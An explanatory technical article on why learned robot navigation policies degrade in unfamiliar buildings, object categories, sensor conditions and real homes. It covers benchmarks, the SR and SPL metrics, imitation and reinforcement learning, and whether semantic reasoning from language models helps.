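# Why learned navigation policies fail in unfamiliar environments, and whether semantic reasoning helps

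## What are learned navigation policies, and what makes an environment unfamiliar?

A learned navigation policy is a rule, acquired through training rather than written by hand, that maps what a robot or simulated agent has observed so far to its next action. Researchers train these policies mostly in computer models of real buildings, by having them copy demonstrations (imitation learning) or by rewarding them for progress as they try things out (reinforcement learning). Many of these policies do well in the buildings they trained in and much worse elsewhere. A common explanation is that they only react to images and lack semantic reasoning, meaning knowledge of what places and objects are and how they go together, which a language model might supply. Researchers use both "reactive" and "semantic reasoning" in more than one sense. "Unfamiliar" is also ambiguous, because a house can be new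 to a policy in several unrelated ways.

### A search for a sofa

In *HM3D-OVON* (Yokoyama, Ramrakhya and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for object search in scanned buildings, a simulated agent might have to find a sofa in a house it has never seen. The agent has the build of a Stretch, a slim wheeled robot, and is 1.41 m tall with its camera at 1.31 m. It starts at a random position and receives the word "sofa". At each step it also receives a colour image, a depth image giving the distance to the visible surfaces, and its displacement and heading since the start. It then takes one of six actions: move forward 0.25 m, turn 30 degrees left or right, tilt the camera 30 degrees up or down, or stop.

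Suppose the first image shows a hallway with two doors. The agent tries the nearer one, finds a bedroom, turns around, and follows the hallway to a larger room where the arm of a sofa shows behind a table. That may take 90 decisions. To avoid going back into the bedroom, the agent needs to remember having been there, because the door looks the same from the hallway as it did before. The policy that Yokoyama and colleagues trained gets this memory by feeding the last 100 steps into a transformer, a type of neural network that can relate any item in a sequence to any other.

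The agent's last decision is to stop, which it must do within 1 m of a sofa and within 500 steps. If it passes the sofa and wanders until its steps run out, it fails. Some early studies counted an episode as a success once the agent came near enough. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) recommended against this because an agent "must not merely stumble upon the goal", and proposed the explicit stop action that is now standard. Requiring the agent to stop lowers scores considerably. In *StopWatch* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the trained policy came within 0.25 m of a valid stopping point in 76% of episodes with new object categories but succeeded in only 52%.

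### Three tasks in scanned buildings

The simplest task, point-goal navigation, is to reach given coordinates, such as a point 5 m north and 10 m east of the start. The agent has no map, but it usually has an idealised GPS and compass that give it the direction and distance of the target at every step. It succeeds if it stops within 0.2 m of the target, and it doesn't need to recognise objects to do so. With those sensors, the task is close to solved. In *DD-PPO*, Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on 2.5 billion steps of experience, and it failed in about one of 1,000 test episodes in new buildings.

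Object-goal navigation, or ObjectNav, is the sofa search: the agent must find any instance of a named category in an unmapped building. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) presents a working group's four conditions for success. The agent must choose to stop, at a place where it physically fits, close to the object's surface (with an initial threshold of 1 m), and with the object in view. A looser form of the last condition requires only that the agent could see the object by turning or tilting its camera on the spot. Versions of the task also differ in their categories. The common version has six (couch, bed, chair, toilet, plant and TV, as listed in *Uni-NaVid*, 2024), whereas HM3D-OVON has 379.

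In instruction following, or vision-and-language navigation (VLN), the agent receives a route description such as "Go past the bathroom and stop next to the bed." Anderson, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Vision-and-Language Navigation*, collected 21,567 such instructions, averaging 29 words, for 7,189 routes through real buildings. Their agent jumped between fixed camera positions about 2 m apart, so a route took only four to six moves. Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond the Nav-Graph*, rebuilt the task so that the agent has a single forward camera and moves freely in steps of 0.25 m and turns of 15 degrees. A route then takes about 56 actions, and the agent can get stuck on furniture. This version, R2R-CE, has become a standard benchmark. Success usually means stopping within 3 m of the end point, a far looser tolerance than in the other two tasks, so a success rate on one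 task is a poor guide to success on another.

All three tasks rely on scans of real interiors. Matterport3D, a widely used collection, covers 90 buildings, including houses, hotels, offices and churches. A simulator loads each scan as a textured 3D model and renders what a camera would show from any position. *Habitat* (Savva, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simulator of the same name that renders thousands of images a second, which makes billions of training steps practical. However, Anderson, Wu and colleagues noted that most of the Matterport3D homes are scrupulously tidy and often luxurious, with very few people or animals in them.

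### How researchers score an episode

Success rate (SR) is the share of episodes that end in success. With $S_i = 1$ if episode $i$ succeeds and 0 otherwise, over $N$ episodes,

$$\mathrm{SR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i .$$

Success weighted by path length (SPL), which Anderson, Chang and colleagues introduced, also takes account of detours. It compares the length $p_i$ of the path the agent took with the length $\ell_i$ of the shortest path to the goal:

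$$\mathrm{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\min\!\Big(1,\ \frac{\ell_i}{p_i}\Big) .$$

Suppose an agent searches for a sofa three times. In the first search, the nearest sofa is 8 m away, and the agent travels 10 m and stops beside it, scoring 8/10 = 0.8. In the second, the sofa is 5 m away, but the agent searches three other rooms first and travels 20 m, scoring 5/20 = 0.25. In the third, it walks straight to the sofa, 6 m away, but continues past without stopping, scoring 0. The success rate is 2/3, or 67%, and SPL is (0.8 + 0.25 + 0)/3 = 0.35. Some researchers also report the oracle success rate, which counts every episode in which the agent entered the success radius at any moment, and which is 100% here. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) points out that a wide gap between oracle success and success indicates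 trouble in learning when to stop.

SPL suits point-goal navigation better than it suits search. Only someone who already knows where a sofa is can be sure of taking the shortest path to it, so even a sensible searcher loses points. In *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), human experts with the same observations as the agent succeeded in 98% of episodes but scored an SPL of only 53.3%. The best automated system in the study had a success rate of 85.3% and an SPL of 47.5%, so it trailed the humans by almost 13 points in success rate but only about 6 in SPL. Liu and colleagues therefore left SPL out of their main comparison. As a supplement, they replaced the shortest path with the path of a program that explores systematically until it finds the goal, and their system's score on one benchmark rose from 36.5% to 50.7%.

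Success rate also has a weakness, which is that it depends on the scan's labels. Liu and colleagues found that agents failed HM3D-OVON episodes when they stopped at a couch that annotators had labeled a sofa. They merged synonyms, dropped the 23% of episodes with faulty annotations, and required the goal to be clearly visible from the stopping point. With these changes, the same system's success rate on new categories was about 16 points higher.

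### Three ways to train a policy

Write $h$ for the history of observations and actions up to the present step, $g$ for the goal, and $\pi(a \mid h, g)$ for the probability that the policy gives to action $a$. Behaviour cloning is ordinary supervised learning on recorded demonstrations. An expert, usually a planning program with access to the full map, solves many episodes, and training raises the probability of the expert's action $a^*$ at each recorded step:

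$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{h \,\sim\, \text{expert's runs}}\big[\log \pi(a^* \mid h, g)\big].$$

The expert, however, seldom walks into a corner, so the recordings contain few examples of getting out of one. DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed, keeps the expert but changes whose situations it labels. The learner first trains on the expert's runs. It then acts for itself, and for every state it visits the expert supplies the action it would have taken there. Those labelled states join all the earlier data, the policy trains again on the whole collection, and the cycle repeats. In navigation the objective amounts to

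$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{h \,\sim\, \text{learner's runs}}\big[\log \pi(a^* \mid h, g)\big].$$

The drawback is that an expert must be available throughout training. Yokoyama and colleagues had to write a new exploration expert that runs in about 1 millisecond, because existing ones took 250 milliseconds per step and would have slowed training too much.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The agent acts and collects rewards, and training makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely. In the point-goal work of Wijmans and colleagues, each step earned a reward for shortening the remaining walking distance, minus a small charge for time, with a bonus at the end proportional to SPL. Computing that distance takes a map, but only during training. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal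 Policy Optimization Algorithms*, with the objective

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\big].$$

The advantage $A_t$ is how much better the outcome after an action was than expected. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the action's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, clipping removes any incentive to push the ratio above 1.2 for a good action or below 0.8 for a bad one. Without such a limit, repeated updates on the same data often change the policy so much that they ruin it.

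Researchers also combine these methods. Yokoyama and colleagues trained their strongest purely end-to-end policy first with DAgger and then with PPO.

### What one camera view leaves out

A camera with a 90-degree field of view shows a quarter of the horizon, and nothing behind a wall. Two hallways can look almost the same on camera even when the goal, say a sofa, is to the left in one and to the right in the other. Decision theorists call such a problem partially observable because the current observation does not determine the state of the world, and so may not determine the best action. An agent can compensate by using its history. Song (2025), in *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize*, therefore defines the navigation policy as a function of the goal and all past observations and actions, and notes that any network with memory can implement this policy.

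Strictly speaking, a reactive policy picks its action from the current view and the goal alone. Few policies in this field fit that definition, but people often apply the label to any end-to-end policy, meaning a single network that goes from camera images directly to movement commands. The end-to-end agents of Wijmans and colleagues, Krantz and colleagues, and Song all contain recurrent networks, which carry a summary of the past from one step to the next. The notation may add to the confusion, because Wijmans and colleagues write their policy as if it depended only on the present observation and then describe a two-layer recurrent network. A policy that has a memory does not necessarily use it well. Critics who call these agents reactive may also mean that the agents never plan ahead explicitly, which is a different complaint from having no memory and requires different evidence.

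Modular systems have separate parts for mapping, recognising objects, choosing where to go and planning a path. They store past observations in a map that a person can inspect.

### Six ways for a setting to be unfamiliar

Engineers call a situation out of distribution when it is unlike the training data. The term is of little use unless one specifies how the situation differs.

- New routes in a known building. Song trained agents on 2,000 pairs of start and goal in each of four buildings, then tested them on 200 other pairs in each. The walls and furniture are the same and only the journey is new.
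- New buildings. Layout and appearance both change. Most benchmarks report a seen split, with test episodes in training buildings, and an unseen split in buildings withheld from training; the difference between the two scores is the generalisation gap. For the best R2R-CE agent of Krantz and colleagues in 2020 it was 5 points, 37% against 32%. The withheld buildings normally come from the same collection as the training ones, as Batra and colleagues recommended. Moving from one collection to another is a harder test, and in point-goal experiments Savva and colleagues found that only agents with depth sensors coped well with it.
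- New object categories. HM3D-OVON tests three sets of goals: categories from training, near-synonyms of them (the agent trained on "couch" and must now find a "sofa"), and categories unlike any in training. All three sets use withheld buildings. Its "seen" split is therefore seen only as regards the categories, and its scores do not give a generalisation gap in the sense above.
- Degraded images. Blur, sensor noise or bad light alter the pixels while the building, the goal and the correct route stay as they were. Errors in the agent's estimate of its own position are a separate disturbance, and so are wheels that slip.
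- Real robots. Here many things change together. The early Habitat experiments, for example, used exact movements and an ideal depth sensor, and no physical robot has either. Wang and colleagues describe end-to-end policies as struggling with this step, and modular systems as often making it more successfully.
- States that the agent's own errors lead to. A policy that turns a little too early may end up facing a wall at an angle that no demonstration contains, in a building it knows well. This is covariate shift, the mismatch between the situations in the demonstrations and those the policy brings about, and one such mistake can lead to others.

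A single test often mixes several of these. An agent searching for a new kind of object in a new house may fail because it does not recognise the object, misjudges the layout, or gets stuck behind a door, and each failure lowers the success rate by the same amount.

### Three meanings of "semantic reasoning"

In the first sense, the policy receives semantic features as input. An object detector might mark which pixels belong to a sofa, and the system then adds those labels to an overhead map, as in the modular systems that Wang and colleagues studied. Yokoyama and colleagues instead feed their policy the output of a network trained to match images with text. Both kinds of input help the policy identify what is in front of the camera, but they don't themselves indicate where an unseen object might be.

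A semantic prior is an expectation about where things are, such as that sofas tend to be in living rooms and a microwave is probably in a kitchen. When Anderson and colleagues defined object search in 2018, they wrote that the agent must know both what a refrigerator looks like and where it may be found. A system can get this prior by having a language model rate each frontier, a stretch of the boundary between explored and unexplored space. It can also learn regularities from training that involves no language. Wijmans and colleagues suspected that their point-goal agent did so well because it had learned how homes and offices are usually laid out.

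The third sense is written reasoning, or chain of thought, in which a model generates text about its situation before it acts. Many recent navigators can do this readily because they are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. The text usually contains a plan, a subtask or a note on how much of the instruction is complete. Some systems generate it during the journey, while others do so only during training.

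A system can have one of the three without the others. A map-based system may use a prior without producing any text, and a model may write at length about a room whose contents it has misidentified. Liu and colleagues built a system that produces text before every action, which they compare to chain of thought. The text states which objects are in view, whether the goal is among them, and how far away it is, so the written reasoning consists of recognition and distance estimation. If such a system finds more sofas, the improvement is not evidence that knowing where people keep their sofas would help.

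## How much worse do policies perform in unfamiliar environments?

Moving a policy to a new building, a new kind of object or a real robot can leave its success rate unchanged or reduce it almost to zero. The size of the drop varies with the kind of change, and two systems can respond to the same change in opposite ways.

### New buildings

*Diagnosing the Environment Bias in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Zhang, Tan and Bansal, 2020) compares the published success rates of ten early agents on Room-to-Room (R2R), the original instruction-following benchmark with fixed camera positions. Nine of them did worse in new buildings than in training buildings, by 9.7 to 30.9 percentage points. The first agent, from Anderson and colleagues, fell from 38.6% to 21.8%. S-Follower fell the most, from 66.4% to 35.5%. It beat the first agent by 28 points in training buildings but by only 14 points in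 new ones.

A gap like this is easy to miss if the training and test sets cover the same places. Touchdown is a task set in city streets, and its original splits do not use separate parts of the city for training and testing. Zhang, Tan and Bansal trained an agent on these splits, and it completed 15.0% of tasks on the development set and 14.2% on the test set. They then divided the city by latitude and trained on one side only. The agent completed 17.5% of tasks on that side and 5.3% on the other.

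Success in new buildings has risen since 2020. *HoloNav-0* (2026) reports 71.6% on R2R-CE, compared with 32% for Krantz and colleagues in 2020, although it uses a panoramic view instead of a single forward camera. It is harder to tell whether the gap between seen and unseen buildings has narrowed, because comparison tables such as the one in *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026) list only the unseen score. *FireNav* (2026), a study of instruction following in simulated indoor fires, gives both. In its tests with free movement, four systems scored between 45.8% and 63.0% on the seen split, and each scored about 6 points lower on the unseen one. That gap is close to the one in 2020, but the success rates are higher.

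None of these gaps measures unfamiliarity alone, because the two splits contain different buildings and one set may be harder. R2R-CE's unseen split has 1,839 episodes but only 11 buildings, so one unusually hard building can noticeably shift the score.

Performance can drop more when a policy moves to another collection of buildings. In *Beyond Transformers*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained an object-search policy in scans of real homes. It succeeded in 29.2% of episodes when tested in HSSD, a collection of synthetic houses, and in 64.5% after 60 million further training steps there. The extra steps also gave the policy more practice at searching in general, so the unfamiliar houses probably account for only part of the 35-point difference.

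### Why a small gap is not the same as good performance

An agent with a larger gap can still perform better in new buildings. The tenth agent in the Room-to-Room comparison had no gap, succeeding in 31% of episodes on both splits. An agent that moved at random would also have a gap close to zero. Another agent, EnvDrop, fell from 62.1% to 52.2%, but it is still the better choice for a new building, where it would complete about 21 more routes in every 100 than the tenth agent. Similarly, the agent Regretful lost 19 points and ALTR lost 9.7, yet Regretful succeeded in 50% of unseen episodes and ALTR in 46.1%.

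*View Invariant Learning for Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (2025) contains a cleaner example, because it compares one system before and after a change in training. ETPNav is an instruction follower that builds a graph of places as it moves. With the camera half a metre below its usual height and tilted by 30 degrees, it succeeded in 36.2% of episodes in buildings seen during training and 36.3% of episodes in unseen buildings. After training with varied camera positions, its success rates rose to 54.8% and 50.2%, and the gap between them grew from almost nothing to 4.6 points. Before the extra training, the unusual camera position probably hurt performance so much that knowing the building no longer helped.

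The gap between an agent's scores in seen and unseen environments helps estimate how much of its skill depends on having trained in a place. Judging whether the agent works in new buildings requires the unseen score itself.

### New object categories

HM3D-OVON isolates the effect of new categories fairly well because its three test splits use the same 36 buildings. Yokoyama and colleagues sorted the test categories into 79 seen, 50 synonyms and 49 unseen, using a language model that scores how close two phrases are in meaning. Each split has 3,000 episodes, according to *Memory Over Maps* (2026).

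They trained the same network by behaviour cloning, by DAgger, by reinforcement learning, and by each of the two imitation methods followed by reinforcement learning. The table gives the success rates in per cent, which Zemskova, Staroverov and colleagues (2025) collected in *OVSegDT*. The systems in the last two rows use a separate, pretrained object detector.

| Method | Seen categories | Synonyms | Unseen categories |
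|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 11.1 | 9.9 | 5.4 |
| DAgger | 18.1 | 15.0 | 10.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 39.2 | 27.8 | 18.6 |
| Behaviour cloning, then reinforcement learning | 20.2 | 15.2 | 8.0 |
| DAgger, then reinforcement learning (DAgRL) | 41.3 | 29.4 | 18.3 |
| VLFM | 35.2 | 32.4 | 35.2 |
| DAgRL with object detector | 38.5 | 39.0 | 37.1 |

Each of the five end-to-end policies succeeded 44% to 60% less often when the categories were new. Behaviour cloning's success rate fell the least, by 5.7 percentage points, but only because it was already low. DAgRL's fell the most, by 23 points.

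The unseen categories do not seem to be inherently harder to find. VLFM, a zero-shot system that builds a map, uses a vision-language model to rate the frontiers, and relies on the detector to spot the goal, scored 35.2% on both seen and unseen categories. DAgRL's failures also suggest that exploration was not the main problem. It never came across the goal in 16.8% to 20.5% of episodes across all three splits. But between seen and unseen categories, the share of episodes in which it ignored a goal it had seen and ran out of time rose from 2.6% to 16.8%, and the share in which it reached the goal but left and stopped elsewhere rose from 2.2% to 17.8%.

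Yokoyama and colleagues therefore added the detector to DAgRL, along with a second policy that walks to whatever the detector finds. The success rate doubled on unseen categories and fell by about 3 points on seen ones. They caution that the detector's training may have included some of the unseen categories. Zemskova and colleagues closed the gap between seen and unseen categories without depth or position sensors. At every step, a pretrained model gives their policy a mask marking the pixels that belong to the goal. With this mask and some changes to the training, the policy succeeded in 43.6% of episodes with seen categories and 44.7% with unseen ones.

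Better memory has not had the same effect. Zhang, Lin and colleagues kept DAgRL's training procedure and replaced the part of the network that combines past observations. One version scored 46.6% on seen categories, 36.6% on synonyms and 20.5% on unseen ones. It beat DAgRL on every split, but the gap between seen and unseen categories widened to 26 points.

The leading systems of 2026 have a much smaller gap. The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) reports 57.7%, 60.1% and 53.1% for a model with about 4 billion parameters, and *HoloNav-0* has since scored higher on both seen and unseen categories. Researchers still cite the drop from 41.3% to 18.3% for DAgRL, a baseline from 2024. *VISOR* (2026), for example, uses it to argue for explicit reasoning.

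### Faulty sensors and reworded instructions

Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *NavTrust*, left the buildings and goals as they were and corrupted what the agent received. They applied eight kinds of image fault, such as blur, darkness, lens flare and dropped frames, as well as four kinds of depth-sensor fault and five kinds of change to the instructions. Every corrupted episode has a clean counterpart, so differences between buildings cannot affect the comparison. Their main measure is the average share of its clean success rate that an agent retains over $K$ corruptions:

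$$\mathrm{PRS} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\mathrm{SR}_k}{\mathrm{SR}_{\text{clean}}} .$$

Five of the seven agents tested use a large language model or a vision-language model. L3MVN uses a language model to estimate where objects are likely to be. WMNav and VLFM use a vision-language model to judge where to search. NaVid and Uni-NaVid are themselves vision-language models, trained to output movements. The other two are ETPNav, which has only a small language encoder for instructions, and PSL, an end-to-end policy for object search.

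Under image faults, VLFM did best, retaining 94% of its success rate. Uni-NaVid retained 64% and NaVid 62% on RxR, a multilingual instruction-following benchmark. All three contain a vision-language model, so having one does not by itself make an agent robust. Jiang and colleagues attribute VLFM's result to its separate depth-based map and the varied images used to pretrain its vision-language model. Performance fell most for agents that rely on a colour camera alone, especially with noisy, low-light images.

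Depth faults reversed the ranking. Random noise in the depth image reduced VLFM from 50% to 0% and L3MVN from 50% to 2%. WMNav, which makes its decisions mostly from colour images, fell only from 55% to 49%, and ETPNav from 56% to 53%. VLFM and L3MVN plan on maps built from depth readings. The noise distorts those maps, so knowing which room an object is likely to be in helps little, because the robot can't plan a route there.

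Large language models did help with reworded instructions. Across all the instruction changes on RxR, NaVid retained 64% of its success rate, Uni-NaVid 58% and ETPNav 48%. ETPNav did particularly badly with instructions in a formal or professional style with rare synonyms. When Jiang and colleagues had a fine-tuned language model rewrite each instruction into the benchmark's usual style before the agent read it, the share retained rose by 14 percentage points for NaVid, 20 for Uni-NaVid and 32 for ETPNav. The advantage of a large model did not extend to new languages. Uni-NaVid, which had seen mostly English instructions, succeeded in 59% of episodes in American English, 12% in Hindi and 11% in Telugu. ETPNav, which had trained on all three, scored between 54% and 60% in each.

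A robot's estimate of its own position can also be wrong. Yokoyama and colleagues added random errors to the agent's movements, and random errors of up to 7 mm and 2 degrees per step to its position readings. On unseen categories, VLFM fell from 35.2% to 29.1% because the errors spoil its map. DAgRL with the detector, which explores from images alone, fell only from 37.1% to 36.9%.

### Six real homes

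Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known test on a real robot, described in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*. They took a Stretch robot to six homes that none of their systems had encountered and ran 60 searches with each of three systems, for a total of about 45 hours of robot time. The robot searched for chairs, couches, potted plants, toilets, TVs and beds. In each search, it could take at most 200 actions and collide at most 20 times.

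The classical system marks detected objects on a map and always explores the nearest frontier, whatever it is looking for. The modular system uses the same kind of map, but a trained component chooses where to look, given the goal and the objects found so far. The end-to-end policy is a recurrent network trained on 80,000 human demonstrations in simulation.

The classical system succeeded in 78% of searches in simulation and 80% in the real homes, the modular system in 81% and 90%, and the end-to-end policy in 77% and 23%. The end-to-end policy succeeded in no more than 30% of searches in any one home.

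The study's headline result, a fall from 77% to 23%, combines figures from two different versions of the policy. Robohub's *Visual navigation to objects in real homes* (2023), by the study's first author, repeats it. Gervet and colleagues first compared four versions in one real home, with ten searches each, then tested the best one in all six homes. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Version | Camera settings in training | Images used to train object recognition | Policy training | Simulation | One real home |
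|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benchmark's | Simulated | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 77 | 0 |
| 2 | Robot's | Simulated | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 71 | 0 |
| 3 | Robot's | Real | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 61 | 10 |
| 4 | Robot's | Real | Imitation only | 48 | 30 |

Version 4, which scored 23% in the six homes, had scored 48% in simulation, so it fell 25 points. Version 1 scored 77% in simulation but failed all ten of its real searches. One of the last two versions succeeded once and the other three times, which is too few successes to show that reinforcement learning did harm. It is clearer that the versions that did best in simulation did worst in the home.

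Gervet and colleagues also scanned this home and rebuilt it in the simulator. The four versions scored 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% in the replica, close to their benchmark results, so the unfamiliar layout and furniture cannot explain the collapse. It must come from differences between the simulated robot and the real one. The most likely cause is the difference between simulated and real images. An object-recognition model trained on simulated images scored 0.45 on a standard accuracy measure in simulation but 0.10 on real images. A model trained on real images dropped less when tested on simulated ones, from 0.50 to 0.35.

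On the robot, the end-to-end policy collided often, returned to places it had already searched, and passed the goal without stopping. Gervet and colleagues suggest that it lacked semantic understanding and long-term memory. They may be right, but the same network succeeded in half of its searches in the replica, so the unfamiliar images probably caused some of this behaviour.

The modular system failed for different reasons in simulation and in reality. It failed in 18.6% of simulated searches: 10.1% because it misrecognised objects, 5.5% because of flaws in the simulator's model of where the robot could walk, and 3.0% because it explored badly. Of its six failures in real homes, five came from the depth sensor, for example when noise closed a doorway on the map or a TV screen reflected the sensor's signal, and the sixth came from poor exploration. The success rate was therefore higher in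 real homes (90%) than in simulation (81%) largely because the scans used in simulation have defects that real homes do not. The 81% is also corrected for 157 searches in which the agent had reached an object of the right kind that the scan's labels omitted. Without that correction, the figure is 67%.

Only the modular system used learned knowledge of where things tend to be, but its lead over the classical system is only weak evidence of the value of that knowledge. The modular system succeeded in eight searches where the classical one failed, and the reverse happened in two. Gervet and colleagues attribute just one of those eight classical failures to poor exploration, and the other seven to recognition errors, depth noise and reflections. The learned component did find the goal by a much shorter route in several searches. But the classical system still succeeded in 80% of searches without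 such knowledge, so a lack of it cannot account for most of the end-to-end policy's failures.

### Real robots in 2026

End-to-end policies trained in simulation can now do better on a real robot, at least in one place. Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran their policy on a four-legged Unitree Go2, which found its goal in 41 of 50 trials. The trials covered only ten different searches (five kinds of object from two starting points), each repeated five times in the same indoor environment.

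*Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?* (Guerrier, Soma and colleagues, 2026) tested five policies trained on recordings of real robots: GNM, ViNT, NoMaD, NaviBridger and CrossFormer. These policies follow a route shown as a series of photographs. The researchers first drove each route by hand to take the photographs, which makes the task easier than searching an unmapped home. They tested the published models without further training on a tracked robot and a four-legged one.

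Even so, three of the five policies collided with something in a straight 3.7 m corridor. NoMaD and CrossFormer did so in all three of their trials and NaviBridger in two, while GNM and ViNT had no collisions. On a 28 m loop through an office, NaviBridger collided in nine of ten trials, GNM in five, NoMaD in two and ViNT in one. Guerrier and colleagues suspect that the training recordings contain too few collisions and recoveries for the policies to learn from.

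In another test the four-legged robot, whose own controller prevents collisions, had to pass two open doors and enter the third. NoMaD and CrossFormer signalled arrival in all five of their trials, but ended an average of 8.0 m and 10.6 m from the goal. GNM, which has the simplest network of the five policies, ended an average of 0.9 m away. It also did best on a 19 m route across a snowy car park, stopping an average of 1.1 m from the goal, compared with 4.8 m for NaviBridger, 10.0 m for ViNT and 10.8 m for NoMaD. All four signalled arrival in every trial. Most of these results rest on three to five trials per policy. The study also has no matching test in places from the training recordings, so it doesn't measure how much worse the policies perform in new places than in familiar ones.

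## Why do policies trained by imitation go wrong away from the demonstrated routes?

A policy trained by imitation faces covariate shift because its own mistakes take it to places the demonstrations never covered. The expert also often has information that the policy lacks, such as a map, and the policy may learn to rely on a clue that accompanies the expert's decisions but does not cause them.

### How small errors add up

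Suppose a policy has learned to copy a route of $T$ steps. At each step on the route it has a probability $e$ of making a mistake that takes it off. The demonstrations never left the route, so the policy has not learned how to get back. The chance that it has left by step $t$ is $1-(1-e)^t$, which is at most $et$. Adding up these chances gives the average number of steps spent off the route:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(1-(1-e)^t\big)\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} e\,t\ =\ \frac{e\,T(T+1)}{2}.$$

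While $eT$ is small, this grows with the square of $T$, because a longer route gives the policy more chances to leave it and more steps to waste afterwards.

If a policy has a 1% chance of leaving the route at each step and never returns, about 37% of runs stay on a 100-step route the whole way, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. The average run spends about 37 steps off the route. (The two figures match only because the chance of leaving per step times the number of steps is 1.) Doubling the route to 200 steps roughly triples the average number of steps off it, to about 114.

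Now give the policy a 20% chance per step of getting back. If $p_t$ is the chance of being off the route at step $t$, then

$$p_{t+1} = 0.8\,p_t + 0.01\,(1-p_t),$$

which levels off at 0.01/0.21, or about 4.8%. Over 100 steps the policy spends an average of 4.6 steps off the route, and over 200 steps about 9.3. It still leaves the route at some point in 63% of the 100-step runs, but each departure lasts only about five steps.

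Suppose each of $T$ steps has a cost between 0 and 1, and the policy disagrees with the expert with probability $e$ in the situations that the expert encounters. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proved that the policy's total cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as $eT^2$. DAgger, which has the expert label the correct actions in situations that the learner gets into, has a better guarantee. Ross and colleagues showed that if $e$ is instead the error rate in the policy's own situations, the excess cost is at most $ueT$. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. An expert can recover from bumping a door frame in a few steps, so $u$ is small. If the robot falls down the stairs, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound again grows with $T^2$.

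Results from recent instruction-following systems mostly support this. In *Joint On-and-Off Policy Learning for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026), a first round of DAgger data raised success in the unseen buildings of R2R-CE from 49.9% to 64.4%, and a second raised it to 68.1%. Some of the gain could come from having more training data, but in *SimpleVLN* (2026), adding a second benchmark's expert demonstrations raised success on R2R-CE by only 3.1 points, while DAgger data later added 7.5.

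*DA-Nav* (2026), a system for following directions across a city, shows more directly that training on recovery examples helps. It succeeded on 59.0% of 239 routes, but on only 29.7% when trained without those examples. The version trained without them strayed less often, with a deviation frequency of 1.31 against 1.85, but did worse because it seldom returned to the route.

In *Nipping the Drift in the Bud* (2026), however, DAgger raised success on R2R-CE only from 57.0% to 57.1%. The paper suggests that the expert's correction at an off-route position confuses the policy because it conflicts with the images gathered on the way. An alternative that first returns the agent to a point on a valid path reached 57.6%, but this improvement is too small to show whether the explanation is right.

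### When copying is enough

The calculation above keeps $e$ at 1% however long the route is, but *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the error per step can fall as the route grows. The paper considers the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert at least once in a run. This probability is the same whichever of them is in control, because both go through the same situations until they first disagree. It depends on the number of demonstrations rather than their length. Longer demonstrations contain more examples, which reduces the error per step.

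Let $J$ be the average total reward, $R$ the largest possible total, $n$ the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies that the network could represent (treated as finite). With probability at least $1-\delta$, the cloned policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the expert $\pi^*$ by at most

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, then $R = 1$ and the loss does not grow with the length of the route. If every step can earn up to 1, then $R = T$ and the loss grows in proportion to $T$. DAgger cannot improve on this growth rate without further assumptions.

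The result holds under four main conditions: training uses the logarithmic loss, the policy uses the same network at every step, the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the network can represent the expert's policy. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, among other tasks, and found that longer runs did not increase the loss significantly. In those experiments the imitator had the same architecture as the expert, which guaranteed that it could represent the expert's policy.

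Navigation policies normally meet the first two conditions, but human demonstrators violate the third because they don't always make the same choice in the same place. When experts vary in this way, the guaranteed bound on error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) finds that with noisy experts, learning from recordings alone can depend exponentially on the length of the task, while learning with the expert available during training does not.

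Navigation breaks the last condition most seriously. The usual demonstrator is a planner that reads the full map, and no network that sees only camera images can reproduce its choices in a new building. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue that the $eT^2$ cost becomes unavoidable when the learner cannot represent the demonstrator and also reaches situations that the demonstrator never visits. Shortest-path demonstrations fit that description, since a planner doesn't enter dead ends. If the demonstrator visits every situation the learner reaches at least occasionally, the cost is at most $CueT$, where $C$ is the largest ratio of how often the learner is in a situation to how often the demonstrator is. People who take wrong turns and correct them may provide some of this coverage.

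*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that learners trained by behaviour cloning did much worse as tasks got longer if they could not see everything their expert saw. The effect was weaker with DAgger. It concludes that the learner's inability to represent the expert may matter more than a shortage of data.

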